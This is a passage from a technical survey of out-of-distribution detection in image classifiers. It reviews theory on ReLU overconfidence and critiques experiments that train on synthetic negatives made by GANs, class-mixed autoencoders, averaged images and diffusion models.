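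Negatives away from the exact midpoint do affect the classifier, but not as intended. With two negatives, at −0.5 and +0.5, and an outlier weight λ of 0.5, training settles at w ≈ 2.6. Confidence drops to 0.93 at the real examples but stays within 10⁻¹¹ of 1 at x = 10. Because wx grows with x, this classifier is always more confident at 10 than at 1, wherever the negatives are.

A reject class has the same problem here. Suppose the logits are −5x for class −1, 5x for class +1 and a constant 2.5 for "reject". The reject class gets a probability of 0.86 at the midpoint and class +1 gets 0.92 at x = 1, as intended, but at x = 10 class +1 again gets a probability of almost 1.

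A network with hidden layers can represent logits that are nonlinear in x. For example, the difference between them could rise to 5 at x = 1, fall to zero at x = 2 and stay there, which would give a confidence of 0.5 everywhere beyond 2. But training with a negative at the midpoint does not push the network toward this shape.

### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied a very common type of network that uses the ReLU activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. They proved that high confidence far from the training data is almost unavoidable for these networks, because their confidence in some class approaches 1 along almost every straight line outwards from the origin.

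The proof starts from the fact that ReLU consists of two straight pieces. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers therefore divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. As there are only finitely many, a line that runs outwards for ever must eventually enter a last region and stay there. In that region, the logit of class k at the point αx is

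f_k(αx) = α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k

where α is how far the input x has been scaled up, and v_k and a_k are the region's weights and constant for that class. The class with the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩ gains on all the others at a steady rate as α grows, and softmax turns an unlimited lead into a probability approaching 1.

The theorem requires that inputs can grow without limit and that no two classes have identical weights v_k in a region. ("Almost every" excludes the rare directions in which different weights happen to tie.) The proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so it also covers networks trained on negatives. The bent shape described above is an exception only because its two logits have exactly equal slopes beyond x = 2. If the slopes differed by 0.01, confidence would climb back to 0.99995 by x = 1,002. Hein and colleagues find such exact equality hardly imaginable in a normally trained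 network and leave open how training could enforce it.

More elaborate measures of uncertainty don't avoid the problem. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several of them also settle at fixed values far from the data, even when they combine multiple ReLU networks. The theorem doesn't cover smooth activation functions, but these don't obviously solve the problem either. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a network that uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The network diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

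Other architectures can avoid it. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples, so all the logits fade to zero at a distance. Hein and colleagues prove that the output is within ε of uniform once the squared distance to the nearest training example reaches

(1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where γ sets how narrow the bumps are and A is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With two classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, confidence stays below 0.51 at every point more than 2.5 units from the data. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting how cells respond to interventions, restates a similar guarantee for a ReLU network that feeds its features into a density model, again under conditions on the network's weights.

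In practice, a classifier can be highly confident on inputs that are not very far from the training data. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until an ordinary classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Their remedy, adversarial training on noise, raised the CIFAR-10 median to 45.3 but did not remove the effect.

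### Negatives around the classes

The theorem allows low confidence over a large but limited area, and an earlier experiment had suggested that a few well-placed negatives could produce it. In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017), Lee, Lee and colleagues drew two classes from normal distributions in the plane. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 units on these points and on 100 negatives with a uniform target.

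When Lee and colleagues scattered the negatives over the square from −50 to 50 in both directions, the classifier remained overconfident in areas near the labelled data. When they restricted the negatives to the square from −20 to 20, the classifier was confident only on the labelled regions and undecided across the rest of the larger square. They inferred that the effect of negatives near the data might spread through the whole space outside it.

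The negatives are also denser in the smaller square, with one per 16 square units instead of one per 100. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of closeness from that of density, and Lee and colleagues expected that more negatives from the large square would give the same result. The negatives also surrounded both classes on every side, which a collection of fish-hens would not do.

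Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether the effect spreads. They centred two classes at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), placed negatives closely around their edges and tested the classifier over the square from −50 to 50. With uniform targets, the classifier was highly confident at many points far from the data. Changing the number of hidden units or input dimensions gave similar results. Sigmoid activations, whose outputs are bounded, made the problem less extreme but did not remove it. Both uniform targets and a reject class worked well when the negatives came from the entire square.

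The one-dimensional example suggests why a thin layer of negatives fails where a thick one succeeds. If the outer negative for class +1 is at x = 2, the difference between the logits can fall from 5 at x = 1 to the required 0 at x = 2, then keep falling at the same rate. By x = 4 it is −10, and the network is 99.995% confident in class −1, which is on the opposite side. Negatives all the way from 2 to 10 would force the difference to level off, so at most a gentle slope would continue past x = 10.

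With a reject class, however, the thin layer was enough for Vernekar and colleagues' network to reject the distant points. Hein and colleagues' theorem still applies to such a network, but near-certainty does no harm if the winning class is "none of the above". To reject the points around the edge, the reject logit must rise above the others on the way out of a class, and if that trend continues, it stays highest further out. Vernekar and colleagues offer this as an intuition and say they cannot guarantee it. The argument also depends on the negatives being outside the classes. With a negative only at the midpoint, the reject logit falls relative to the nearest class's logit on the way out, as in the example with logits of −5x, 2.5 and 5x.

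### A generator that looks for the edge

In an image dataset, nobody can draw a ring around the classes by hand. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed to learn the negatives with a generative adversarial network (GAN). This is a pair of networks: a generator that produces images, and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. They trained both together with the classifier on one objective:

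E_real[−log p_y] + β E_gen[KL(u‖p)] + { E_real[log D(x)] + E_gen[log(1 − D(x))] }

E_real and E_gen are averages over labelled and generated images, p_y is the classifier's probability for the correct label, and D(x) is the discriminator's probability that x is real. The classifier's updates reduce the first two parts, so it learns the labels and its outputs on generated images become more uniform. The discriminator's updates increase the part in braces. The generator's updates reduce the second and third parts, which favours realistic images for which the classifier's outputs are close to uniform.

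These two pressures work against each other. An image from the middle of the "hen" class passes as real, but the classifier labels it confidently. Static might leave the classifier undecided, but the discriminator rejects it as fake. The compromise should be an image at the edge of the data. But an ordinary classifier is undecided mainly along its class boundary, so early in training the second part of the objective pushes the generator towards images between classes. The objective doesn't reward covering the rest of the edge, and the generator can satisfy both pressures by producing images from one well-chosen spot.

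Lee and colleagues tested their generator on two clusters of points in the plane. It produced points around the edges of the clusters, while an ordinary GAN produced points inside them. But they had already trained the classifier on negatives drawn from a box around the data, so its predictions were uncertain in the right places before the generator's training began. Vernekar and colleagues object that a method for finding negatives shouldn't need negatives to begin with.

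They repeated the test without this head start. Even after much tuning, the generated points lay close to the data but covered only part of the edge, with too little variety to improve detection much. They expect the problem to be worse in higher dimensions. Lee and colleagues also state that their training is guaranteed to converge because each step lowers the objective, but the discriminator's steps don't lower it. The joint training improved detection on small images, but that doesn't show that the generator had found the entire edge.

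### Close negatives or varied ones

The choice of negatives matters if training can't cover everything outside the classes. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model to argue for negatives that are both varied and close to the known data. In the model, the known data are normally distributed around 0, the training outliers around a′, and the unknown data met at test time around a. The best detector for separating the known data from the training outliers is a flat boundary halfway between 0 and a′.

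Suppose each cloud has a standard deviation of 1, and the training outliers and the unknown data are both centred 4 units to the right of the known data. The boundary is then at 2, and the detector misses 2.3% of the unknown data. If the training outliers are 8 units away instead, the boundary moves to 4 and the detector misses half of the unknown data. If the unknown data are 4 units to the left, it misses practically all of them, however far to the right the training outliers are. Mirzaei and colleagues show that in this worst case, with very tight clouds, the error rate is 50% on an even mix of known and unknown data. Training outliers spread over a whole sphere around the known data, at the same distance as the unknown data, reduce the error to zero. A set of fish-hens resembles the single cloud of training outliers, because it lies entirely on one side of the fish region.

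In *POEM*, Ming, Fan and Li (2022) argue for training on outliers close to the estimated outer boundary. For each pass through the data, their method picks 50,000 outliers from a pool of 400,000 photographs, preferring those closest to that boundary. Each outlier x gets a boundary score of −|f(x)|, where f(x) is the logit of the probability that x is an outlier, so the score is highest where that probability is one half. Since the boundary is only an estimate, POEM draws f at random from a range of plausible versions before each selection, which gives it a chance to pick useful outliers that a single best estimate would miss.

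Their theorem assumes that the features of known images and outliers form two normal clouds of equal spread σ, centred at μ and −μ, and that the distance between them is large compared with σ. The classifier uses the difference between the two sample averages as its direction, θ. Its error rate falls as μ·θ/(σ‖θ‖) rises, and Ming and colleagues derive a lower limit on this quantity:

(‖μ‖² − σ^(1/2)‖μ‖^(3/2) − σ²ε/2) / (2√(σ²(d + 1/σ)/n + ‖μ‖²))

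d is the number of features, n is the number of outliers, and ε is an upper bound on the average of |f| over the selected outliers. Choosing outliers closer to the boundary lowers ε, which raises the limit.

But this only compares near-boundary outliers with ones slightly farther from the boundary. Applying the same steps to randomly drawn outliers removes the ε term and the factor of 2 in the denominator, so the limit roughly doubles. With σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 10, the numerator over the same square root is 68 for random outliers and 34 for near-boundary ones, whether ε is 0 or 1. This difference makes sense for a classifier that compares averages, because picking outliers near the boundary brings the two averages closer together. The theorem does not cover classifiers that fit the boundary more directly, which could well benefit from near-boundary outliers.

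The experiments are better evidence for POEM than the theorem is. On CIFAR-100, POEM's average FPR95 over six test sets was 15.1%, compared with 19.3% for random outliers with the same energy loss. Tripling the number of random outliers gave 19.2%, so the gain did not come from the number of outliers. On CIFAR-10, POEM reduced average FPR95 from 4.6% to 2.5%.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) argue for using varied training outliers. Many possible detectors can be perfect on the known images and the training outliers but differ on other inputs. The worst of these detectors determines one term in an upper bound on the test error. Adding a new kind of outlier rules out some of them and adds none, so this term can only stay the same or fall.

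The argument requires every training outlier to be a genuine unknown, and the network to be flexible enough to be right about all of them at once. It also compares only upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that the actual error falls. Under its assumptions, adding any new kind of outlier can't hurt, so the argument doesn't show which kind to add first.

Their method, diverseMix, creates variety by averaging pairs of outliers. It gives more weight to the outlier that the classifier still scores as more like a known image, treating that one as newer to the classifier. These are mixtures of unknown classes, not of known ones like the fish and hen. Yao and colleagues assume that a mixture of two outliers from different classes belongs to neither class, but their proof also requires that it not belong to a known class. This requirement can easily fail in two dimensions. If outliers surround a known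 class, the average of two on opposite sides can fall in the middle of it. Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel is unlikely to produce a convincing picture of a third thing, so the assumption is safer for images than for the two-dimensional plots that illustrate it.

Variety helped in practice. On CIFAR-100, using fewer outlier images from 1,000 categories made little difference, but using fewer categories with the same number of images made detection much worse. FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 16.3% without mixing, 12.6% with ordinary mixup between outliers and 8.5% with diverseMix. On ImageNet-200, compared with the energy loss on unmixed outliers, diverseMix cut FPR95 from 58.1% to 48.6% on far-OOD images. On near-OOD images, the group that in-between images are supposed to help with, it cut FPR95 only from 60.7% to 59.8%.

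### From the plane to images

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can only move a limited distance from the data, and Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't strictly apply. Ordinary classifiers are still overconfident within those limits. When Hein and colleagues clipped their scaled-up noise back to the valid range, the classifiers gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

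The number of negatives needed is harder to carry over from two dimensions to images. Lee and colleagues' 100 points in the smaller square are equivalent to a ten-by-ten grid. The same spacing in d dimensions takes 10^d points, or 10^3,072 for a CIFAR image, which consists of 3,072 numbers. Rocha and colleagues note more generally that the number of training examples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

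Yet outlier exposure works with far fewer than 10^3072 images, as Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show. Photographs occupy a tiny, highly structured part of pixel space, and a network can learn features from one negative that apply to many others. A two-dimensional plot lacks this structure, so it can't show how well those features generalize.

Distance also means something different for images than for points in the plane. In the plane, the midpoint of the straight line between two clusters is between them in the ordinary sense. The pixel average of a fish and a hen looks like a double exposure, while the fused fish-hen is a different point in pixel space, and a network may treat the two very differently. Training on outliers also doesn't necessarily make an image easy to reject just because it looks very different from the training images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods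 Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 improved detection for most test sets of unfamiliar classes, but not for MNIST digits, probably because they look so unlike natural photographs.

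## Experiments on small images with mixed-class negatives

The experiments closest to the 2020 proposal are the most direct tests of whether negatives built from the known classes help on real images. But they mostly use images only 32 pixels wide, and an ordinary classifier from a few years later outperforms the best method in the earliest of them.

### Photographs and house numbers

After their two-dimensional experiments, Lee and colleagues used two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (digits cropped from photographs of house numbers). They trained a 13-layer network on each, using the other dataset's images as negatives with a uniform target. They then repeated the training with negatives from their boundary-seeking GAN, which needs no outside images.

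The table gives the percentage of unknown images that the classifier rejects (100% minus FPR95), so higher is better. TinyImageNet contains shrunken photographs of objects in 200 classes, and LSUN contains shrunken photographs of scenes.

| Known classes | Unknown images | No negatives | Real negatives | Generated negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 99.9 (same source as the negatives) | 90.1 |
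| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3 | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7 | 99.8 (same source as the negatives) | 25.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6 | 9.9 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0 | 10.5 | 39.1 |

After training on CIFAR-10 negatives, the digit classifier rejected images of objects and scenes that were not in its training data. The photograph classifier, trained with house numbers (SVHN) as negatives, rejected house numbers almost perfectly but became slightly worse at rejecting other photographs. Lee and colleagues attributed this to SVHN covering too little of the range of images the classifier would be given. A reject class trained on the same house numbers did even worse, catching 99.6% of house numbers but 0.0% of the images from either TinyImageNet or LSUN.

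The generated negatives helped in every row, though the CIFAR-10 classifier still failed to reject 61% of LSUN scenes. Lee and colleagues also added a term that rewards the generator for variety. This raised the rejection rate for LSUN from 39.1% to 49.1% but lowered it for house numbers from 25.4% to 13.2%, about the same as without negatives.

The results probably overstate how well the method works. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each outlier dataset to choose the training settings, and they report the best test result for each method. The CIFAR-10 baseline was also weak, with an accuracy of only 80% and an AUROC on LSUN of 41%, which is worse than guessing.

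One useful control was an ordinary GAN trained to imitate the training images. Its output often improved detection too, but the boundary-seeking generator did better in every case. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training on slightly wrong pictures of known classes, whether or not they lie near the boundary.

### Undecided or confidently wrong

The boundary-seeking generator searches for images on which the classifier is undecided, but a uniform target produces only small gradients on such images. With ten classes, the gradient is zero if the output is already uniform, and 0.89 on the leading logit if the classifier is 99% confident. If the classifier gives a fish-hen a probability of 0.5 for each of its two classes, the gradient is 0.4 on both logits.

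Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, therefore reversed the generator's goal. They train the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as fake but the classifier labels confidently. They then train the classifier to give a uniform output on those images, so the generator has to produce new ones that the classifier still labels confidently.

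They compared the two generators on handwritten characters in 47 classes. The boundary-seeking generator produced images that looked like complete characters, while theirs produced well-defined fragments. A classifier trained with the fragments as negatives detected pictures of clothing almost as well as one trained on clothing pictures. On CIFAR-10, their method's average AUROC over SVHN, ImageNet and LSUN was about 12% higher than that of Lee and colleagues' method.

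This approach suits the problem of confidence far from the data, because the generator can produce images wherever the classifier is overconfident. This freedom also means that nothing keeps the images close to the known classes or makes them cover every side of a class. The approach also suggests choosing fused images that the classifier is confident about. A fish-hen that it classifies as a hen with 95% confidence is more useful for training than one it is already unsure about.

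Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, gave up on GANs because they covered too little of the edge. They used a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code and a class label. From it they made two kinds of negatives:

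- They changed training images in directions that the decoder cannot produce, which mostly altered the background.
- They decoded codes from the rim of each class's cluster, at the distance that encloses 95% of the training images.

Both kinds of negatives surround each known class separately, without mixing classes, and the classifier learns to put them in a reject class. For an MNIST digit classifier, FPR95 on handwritten letters was 1.6%, compared with 28.0% for ordinary softmax confidence.

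The hardest tests split a single dataset into known and unknown classes. With the digits 0 to 4 known and 5 to 9 unknown, FPR95 worsened from 18.2% for the ordinary classifier to 23.0% with mixed-class negatives. With Fashion-MNIST split the same way, it fell from 73.5% to 19.7%. Vernekar and colleagues tested only these small greyscale images and left colour photographs for later work.

### Two class labels at once

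A generator that takes a class label can also make in-between images if it is given more than one label at once. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2022) did this in *CMG* ("class-mixed generation") with a conditional variational autoencoder. They trained it with one class code per image, then gave the decoder a blend of two or more codes and used its output as negatives.

Wang and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier and the autoencoder on the labelled images, then fine-tuned the classifier with the negatives. They tested two versions, one with a softmax loss and one with an energy loss. Both were tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with some classes held back as unknown, and on CIFAR-10 against other datasets, including CIFAR-100.

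The researchers were surprised to find that training a classifier from the start on labelled images and negatives together was "a very poor choice", and that fine-tuning worked much better. They reported better detection than any earlier method, with at most a tenth of the computing time of contrastive learning, then the strongest approach. The method performed much worse when other researchers repeated it, as described below.

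Wahd (2024), in *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, replaced the autoencoder with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing random noise in many small steps. For a two-class model of cats and dogs, the training labels are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the label for a mixed image is (1, 1). Wahd describes this as interpolation, but the midpoint between the two labels would be (0.5, 0.5), whereas (1, 1) sets both classes to full strength. With "airplane" and "automobile", the model produced varied objects with features of both. These are the images most similar to the fish-hen in this group of experiments.

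The classifier was a ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10 as the known data. The table shows AUROC for the ordinary softmax version, scored by confidence. The last column shows how much the negatives reduced the share of ID–OOD pairs ranked in the wrong order.

| Unknown images | No negatives | Mixed-label negatives | Reduction in wrongly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.913 | 0.919 | 7% |
| SVHN | 0.955 | 0.962 | 16% |
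| TinyImageNet, resized | 0.950 | 0.973 | 46% |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.937 | 0.975 | 60% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.837 | 0.976 | 85% |

Accuracy on the known classes fell from 96.98% to 96.54%, or 44 more errors on the 10,000 test images. Ordinary classifiers had also improved since the work of Lee and colleagues. Their network had an AUROC of 0.751 on resized LSUN scenes when trained with generated negatives, while Wahd's baseline had 0.962 without any negatives.

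Wahd compared training with mixed-label negatives only to training without negatives. The experiment included no real outliers, single-label images from the same diffusion model or other synthetic images, so it can't show that the improvement came from mixing the labels.

### Averages of ten images

In *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data*, Zhao, Cao and Lin (2022) created mixed images without a generator by averaging ten randomly chosen training images pixel by pixel. They gave each averaged image a complementary label, which names a class that the image does not belong to. This label is the class of one of the ten original images, picked at random. If the network gives that class probability p, the loss is −log(1 − p), which is small when p is small.

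This target does not directly require low confidence. Suppose the classes are fish, hen and truck, and the image is a recognisable mix of fish and hen. Its complementary label is sometimes "not fish" and sometimes "not hen", so the network can bring the loss to zero by assigning all the probability to "truck". The method works on averages of ten images because the network can hardly identify their ingredients. Any class might then be the one ruled out, so spreading the probability evenly minimises the expected loss. With two clearly visible ingredients, the same loss could train the classifier to be confident in a class that is not in the image.

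Zhao and colleagues also give a theorem that up to 1,000 randomly chosen images will almost always leave out at least one known class. This is wrong for random draws, because the proof treats every way of dividing the images into groups as equally likely. Twenty images drawn from ten equally common classes include all ten about 21% of the time, and a hundred images practically always do. The mistake doesn't harm the method, because ruling out every class equally is another way to train for a uniform output.

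They fine-tuned a trained ResNet-18 on equal numbers of labelled images and averages. Over eight sets of unknown images, mean AUROC rose from 78.7% to 82.4% with CIFAR-10 as the known data, from 92.7% to 95.8% with SVHN, and from 75.1% to 78.6% with ten classes of larger ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed close to the original network's. Retraining from scratch gave a mean AUROC of 81.7% on CIFAR-10, so fine-tuning was better here too, but by a much smaller margin than Wang and colleagues describe.

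The method also beat seven rivals, including outlier exposure, which scored 78.1% on CIFAR-10. But Zhao and colleagues gave the rivals no real outliers. For outlier exposure, they used training images distorted with noise instead, which left it slightly worse than a network with no negatives. The result therefore shows little about how averaged images compare with real photographs of other things.

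For the 2020 proposal, Zhao and colleagues tried averaging 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 images and found that detection improved with the number, though the gains were small by 20. Averages of five still looked much like the original photographs, and training the classifier to reject them lowered its confidence on known images. They did not try averages of two, but the trend suggests that these would make poor negatives under this method.

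The network also may not be learning to reject the mixture of classes. Averaging ten unrelated images cuts their contrast to about a third, because the variation around the mean falls by a factor of the square root of ten, so a network could do well on these negatives by rejecting blurry, low-contrast pictures. Averages of ten images from the same class would have tested this. Zhao and colleagues instead replaced the averages with random noise or rotated training images, and both did worse. Replacing the complementary labels made less difference. The alternatives they tried, including random probabilities, lowered AUROC by only about one percentage point.

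Later methods still average images. *Multiple Input Mixup*, from *Towards Reliable AI Model Deployments* (2023), reached a mean AUROC of 0.970 on CIFAR-10, slightly below outlier exposure's 0.982. On CIFAR-100 it was far ahead, with 0.880 against 0.718. But outlier exposure scored only 0.536 on one version of TinyImageNet in that comparison, barely better than guessing, which suggests that its outliers were badly chosen or its training went wrong.

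*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) uses half-and-half blends of two classes as stand-in outliers. The paper describes these blends as staying within the known distribution and covering too little of the input space, so it adds an equal number of artificial feature vectors from the low-probability edge of the training data.

### Why the nearest images gain least

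In Wahd's softmax results, in-between images helped least on CIFAR-100, even though it is the test set most similar to the known classes and had more room for improvement than any other except noise. This contradicts the expectation that they help most with unknown images that resemble the known classes. The comparison by Zhao and colleagues shows a similar but less clear pattern. Their method beat the next best by 1.4 percentage points of AUROC on house numbers and by 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

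One likely reason is that unknown classes are seldom mixtures of known ones. A wolf from CIFAR-100, for example, looks like a dog but not like a mixture of a dog and an airplane. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, so 24 of its 45 possible pairs combine an animal with a vehicle. Hybrids of dogs and airplanes help define the boundary of the dog class in the direction of airplanes, but not in the direction of wolves. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021), a method for known classes that are hard to tell apart, avoids this limitation by blending an image from a known class with a real outlier and giving the blend a soft target. Its blends therefore lie between a known class and an outlier rather than between two known classes.

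Another possibility is that the classifier learns to recognise the generator's flaws. Synthetic hybrids may have odd textures or blurred edges, and spotting these is easier than judging whether an object combines two classes. This should help the classifier reject noise, where Wahd found the largest gain, but help little with CIFAR-100, whose photographs come from the same collection as those in CIFAR-10 and went through the same processing. The small gain on SVHN fits this explanation less well.

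The labelled images also limit how much any negative can lower confidence on inputs close to a class. If the features of wolves and dogs overlap, lowering confidence on wolves also lowers it on some dogs, which increases the ordinary loss on labelled dogs. More negatives of the same kind would not remove this conflict, because the network would need features that separate the two animals.

Some of Wahd's other results are apparent exceptions to this pattern. With scaled cosine, a loss based on the angle between feature vectors, AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.869 to 0.934. That model's accuracy also rose, from 92.28% to 96.78%, while the other models lost 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. The scaled cosine baseline had probably trained badly, so much of the gain was probably recovery from that. With four other losses of this family, AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose by 0.009 to 0.058, but none reached the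 0.913 that plain softmax had without negatives.

### When a negative still shows a known class

A decoder given the codes for both "cat" and "dog" may draw an ordinary cat. With a uniform target, that image trains the classifier to be less confident when it correctly identifies cats. Lee and colleagues had already noticed that their generator, when trained on MNIST, still produced some images that looked like digits. *MultiOOD* (2024), which concerns data that combine input types such as video and sound, reports that mixing randomly chosen classes puts unwanted samples inside the known data. Its method mixes only neighbouring classes.

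In *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with real outliers and replaced a growing share of them with images of the known classes. FPR95 rose from 35.7% with no outliers replaced to 64.2% with three quarters replaced.

Their remedy, Auxiliary Task-based OOD Learning (ATOL), accepts that some generated images will look like horses or ships. It builds a second, artificial detection task out of generated images and connects it to the real one:

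1. The generator turns lists of random numbers, called latent codes, into images. ATOL marks out one tight cluster of codes for each known class. Images from these clusters act as stand-ins for known images, and images from the remaining codes act as stand-ins for unknown ones.
2. Extra training makes the generator roughly preserve distances, so that codes far apart produce images far apart and the two groups don't overlap.
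3. The classifier trains on the real labelled images and on both groups of stand-ins, with class labels for the "known" group and a uniform target for the "unknown" group.
4. An alignment loss pulls the features of each stand-in class towards those of the corresponding real class.

If the last step works, the classifier treats real horses like stand-in horses, which it has learned to separate from the stand-in unknowns. A stand-in horse doesn't have to look like a horse. Zheng and colleagues prove that the stand-in unknowns are safe to use as negatives if the classifier has already mastered the artificial task and the features match, but they don't guarantee that training will achieve these conditions.

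On CIFAR-10, removing any part of the method raised FPR95. It was 14.5% for the full method, 22.3% without the alignment loss, 41.1% without the distance-preserving step and 87.6% when the two groups of codes could overlap.

Zheng and colleagues also reran the older generator methods with the same classifier architecture. These included G2D, which uses images that a GAN produces early in training, before they closely resemble the data. The table shows average FPR95 in percent for three sets of known classes.

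| Negatives | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided images (Lee and colleagues) | 55.6 | 76.7 | 85.5 |
| Confidently wrong images (Sricharan and Srivastava) | 31.6 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Images around each class (Vernekar and colleagues) | 26.7 | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| Images from a half-trained GAN (G2D) | 31.8 | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| Mixed class codes (Wang and colleagues) | 39.8 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
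| ATOL (Zheng and colleagues) | 14.7 | 55.2 | 51.8 |

Looking for confident mistakes worked better than looking for images the classifier was undecided about on all three datasets, although the difference on CIFAR-100 was under two points. Mixed class codes came last on CIFAR-100 and second to last on CIFAR-10, but the comparison may not be quite fair to them. Zheng and colleagues had an interest in the success of their own method, and they write that all the methods used the same generator, which leaves it unclear whether the mixing method kept its autoencoder. The comparison by Zhao and colleagues, who had the same kind of interest, favoured mixing. On CIFAR-10, their averages of ten images reached a mean AUROC of 82.4%, against 78.1% for the GAN method of Lee and colleagues.

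A further test suggests that the images' content matters even less. With a generator that had not been trained on images, ATOL had an FPR95 of 20.8% on CIFAR-10 and 65.7% on CIFAR-100, better than every older method in the table. Content still had some effect, since a much stronger generator, BigGAN, lowered these figures to 8.6% and 36.7%. But the test sets in the CIFAR experiments contained textures, house numbers and scenes, so the results don't show whether images without recognisable content would help with unknown animals.

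### The missing controls

None of these experiments compares fused negatives with an equal number of random ones while keeping everything else the same. Such a test could use Wahd's diffusion model and four copies of a single trained classifier. The first copy would train on two-label images, and the second on the same number of one-label images, which would carry the same traces of the generator. The third would train on randomly chosen photographs of other things, and the fourth would get the same amount of extra training without negatives. All the negatives would have the same target and weight. If the first copy did better than the second on CIFAR-100, mixing the classes would be the likely cause.

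The test would also need several runs of each version. A gain of 0.006 in AUROC, like the one on CIFAR-100, could easily come from a different random starting point, and Wahd reports no spread between runs. Somebody would also have to look at a sample of the two-label images and count how many show an ordinary cat.

Even then, the result would apply to a different kind of image from the one Addepalli and colleagues proposed in 2020. All the mixed-class methods here need the original training images, either to average them or to train a generator, while the 2020 method needs only a trained classifier. Its images can contain any pattern the classifier responds to, including patterns that appear in no photograph, and none of these experiments used such images as negatives.

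## Experiments with negatives made by large diffusion models

Most of the generators in the small-image experiments were trained only on the classifier's own training images. Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, was trained on 5 billion captioned images from the web and can generate convincing photographs at 512 × 512 pixels. Since 2023, researchers have used it to make negatives for both ImageNet and small-image classifiers. These negatives look far more realistic, but they depend on a great deal of data from outside the classifier's training set.

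### From an embedding to a picture

A text-to-image model first passes the prompt, such as "a photo of a hen", through a text encoder, which turns it into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning). A diffusion network then turns random noise into a picture, often over about 50 steps. At each step it estimates the noise with and without the prompt, and combines the two:

estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

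A larger s makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Because this network receives only numbers, a researcher can replace the embedding of "hen" with numbers that match no word, and the network will still produce a picture.

The idea of sampling outliers as features came from *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which generates no images. VOS fitted a normal distribution to each class's features from the last hidden layer of a network, drew random points from these distributions, and kept the least likely ones as outliers. A small extra network then learned to tell real features from outliers by their energy. VOS was mainly meant for object detection, in which a network locates and names the objects in a scene. With the PASCAL VOC photographs as known data and MS-COCO photographs as unknown, it lowered FPR95 from 56.9% for the plain energy score to 47.5%.

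Nobody can look at a VOS outlier to see what it represents. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, therefore turned sampled features into pictures. Their method, Dream-OOD, trains an image encoder so that the features of a hen photograph point in nearly the same direction as the embedding of the word "hen". The loss is

−log [ exp(T(y)·z / t) / Σ_j exp(T(j)·z / t) ]

where z is the image's feature vector scaled to length 1, T(j) is the embedding of class name j, y is the correct class and t is a temperature. After this training, Stable Diffusion can draw from a point among the hen photographs much as it draws from the word.

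Dream-OOD then looks for training images whose features lie far from their neighbours, adds random noise to those features several times, and keeps the version furthest from the training data. This version replaces "hen" in the prompt. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, a classifier trained with the resulting pictures had an average FPR95 of 38.8%, compared with 48.1% for an ordinary classifier's confidence. The best method without negatives, ReAct, which only caps unusually large activations in a trained network, reached 41.2%. *Dream-Box* (2025) applies diffusion models to object detection, but its results were only comparable to those of earlier methods.

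### BOOD, step by step

Dream-OOD looks for sparsely populated regions, which can lie on any side of a class. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, wanted outliers near the boundaries between known classes, which brings their method much closer to the in-between images of the 2020 proposal. It works as follows:

1. BOOD trains an image encoder with Dream-OOD's alignment loss. The class name whose embedding is most similar in direction to an image's features becomes the predicted class.
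2. It nudges every number in a training image's features up or down by 0.015, whichever raises the loss for the correct class, and repeats this until the predicted class changes or 100 steps have passed. The number of steps serves as a measure of distance from the class boundary.
3. It keeps the 5% of features that needed the fewest steps.
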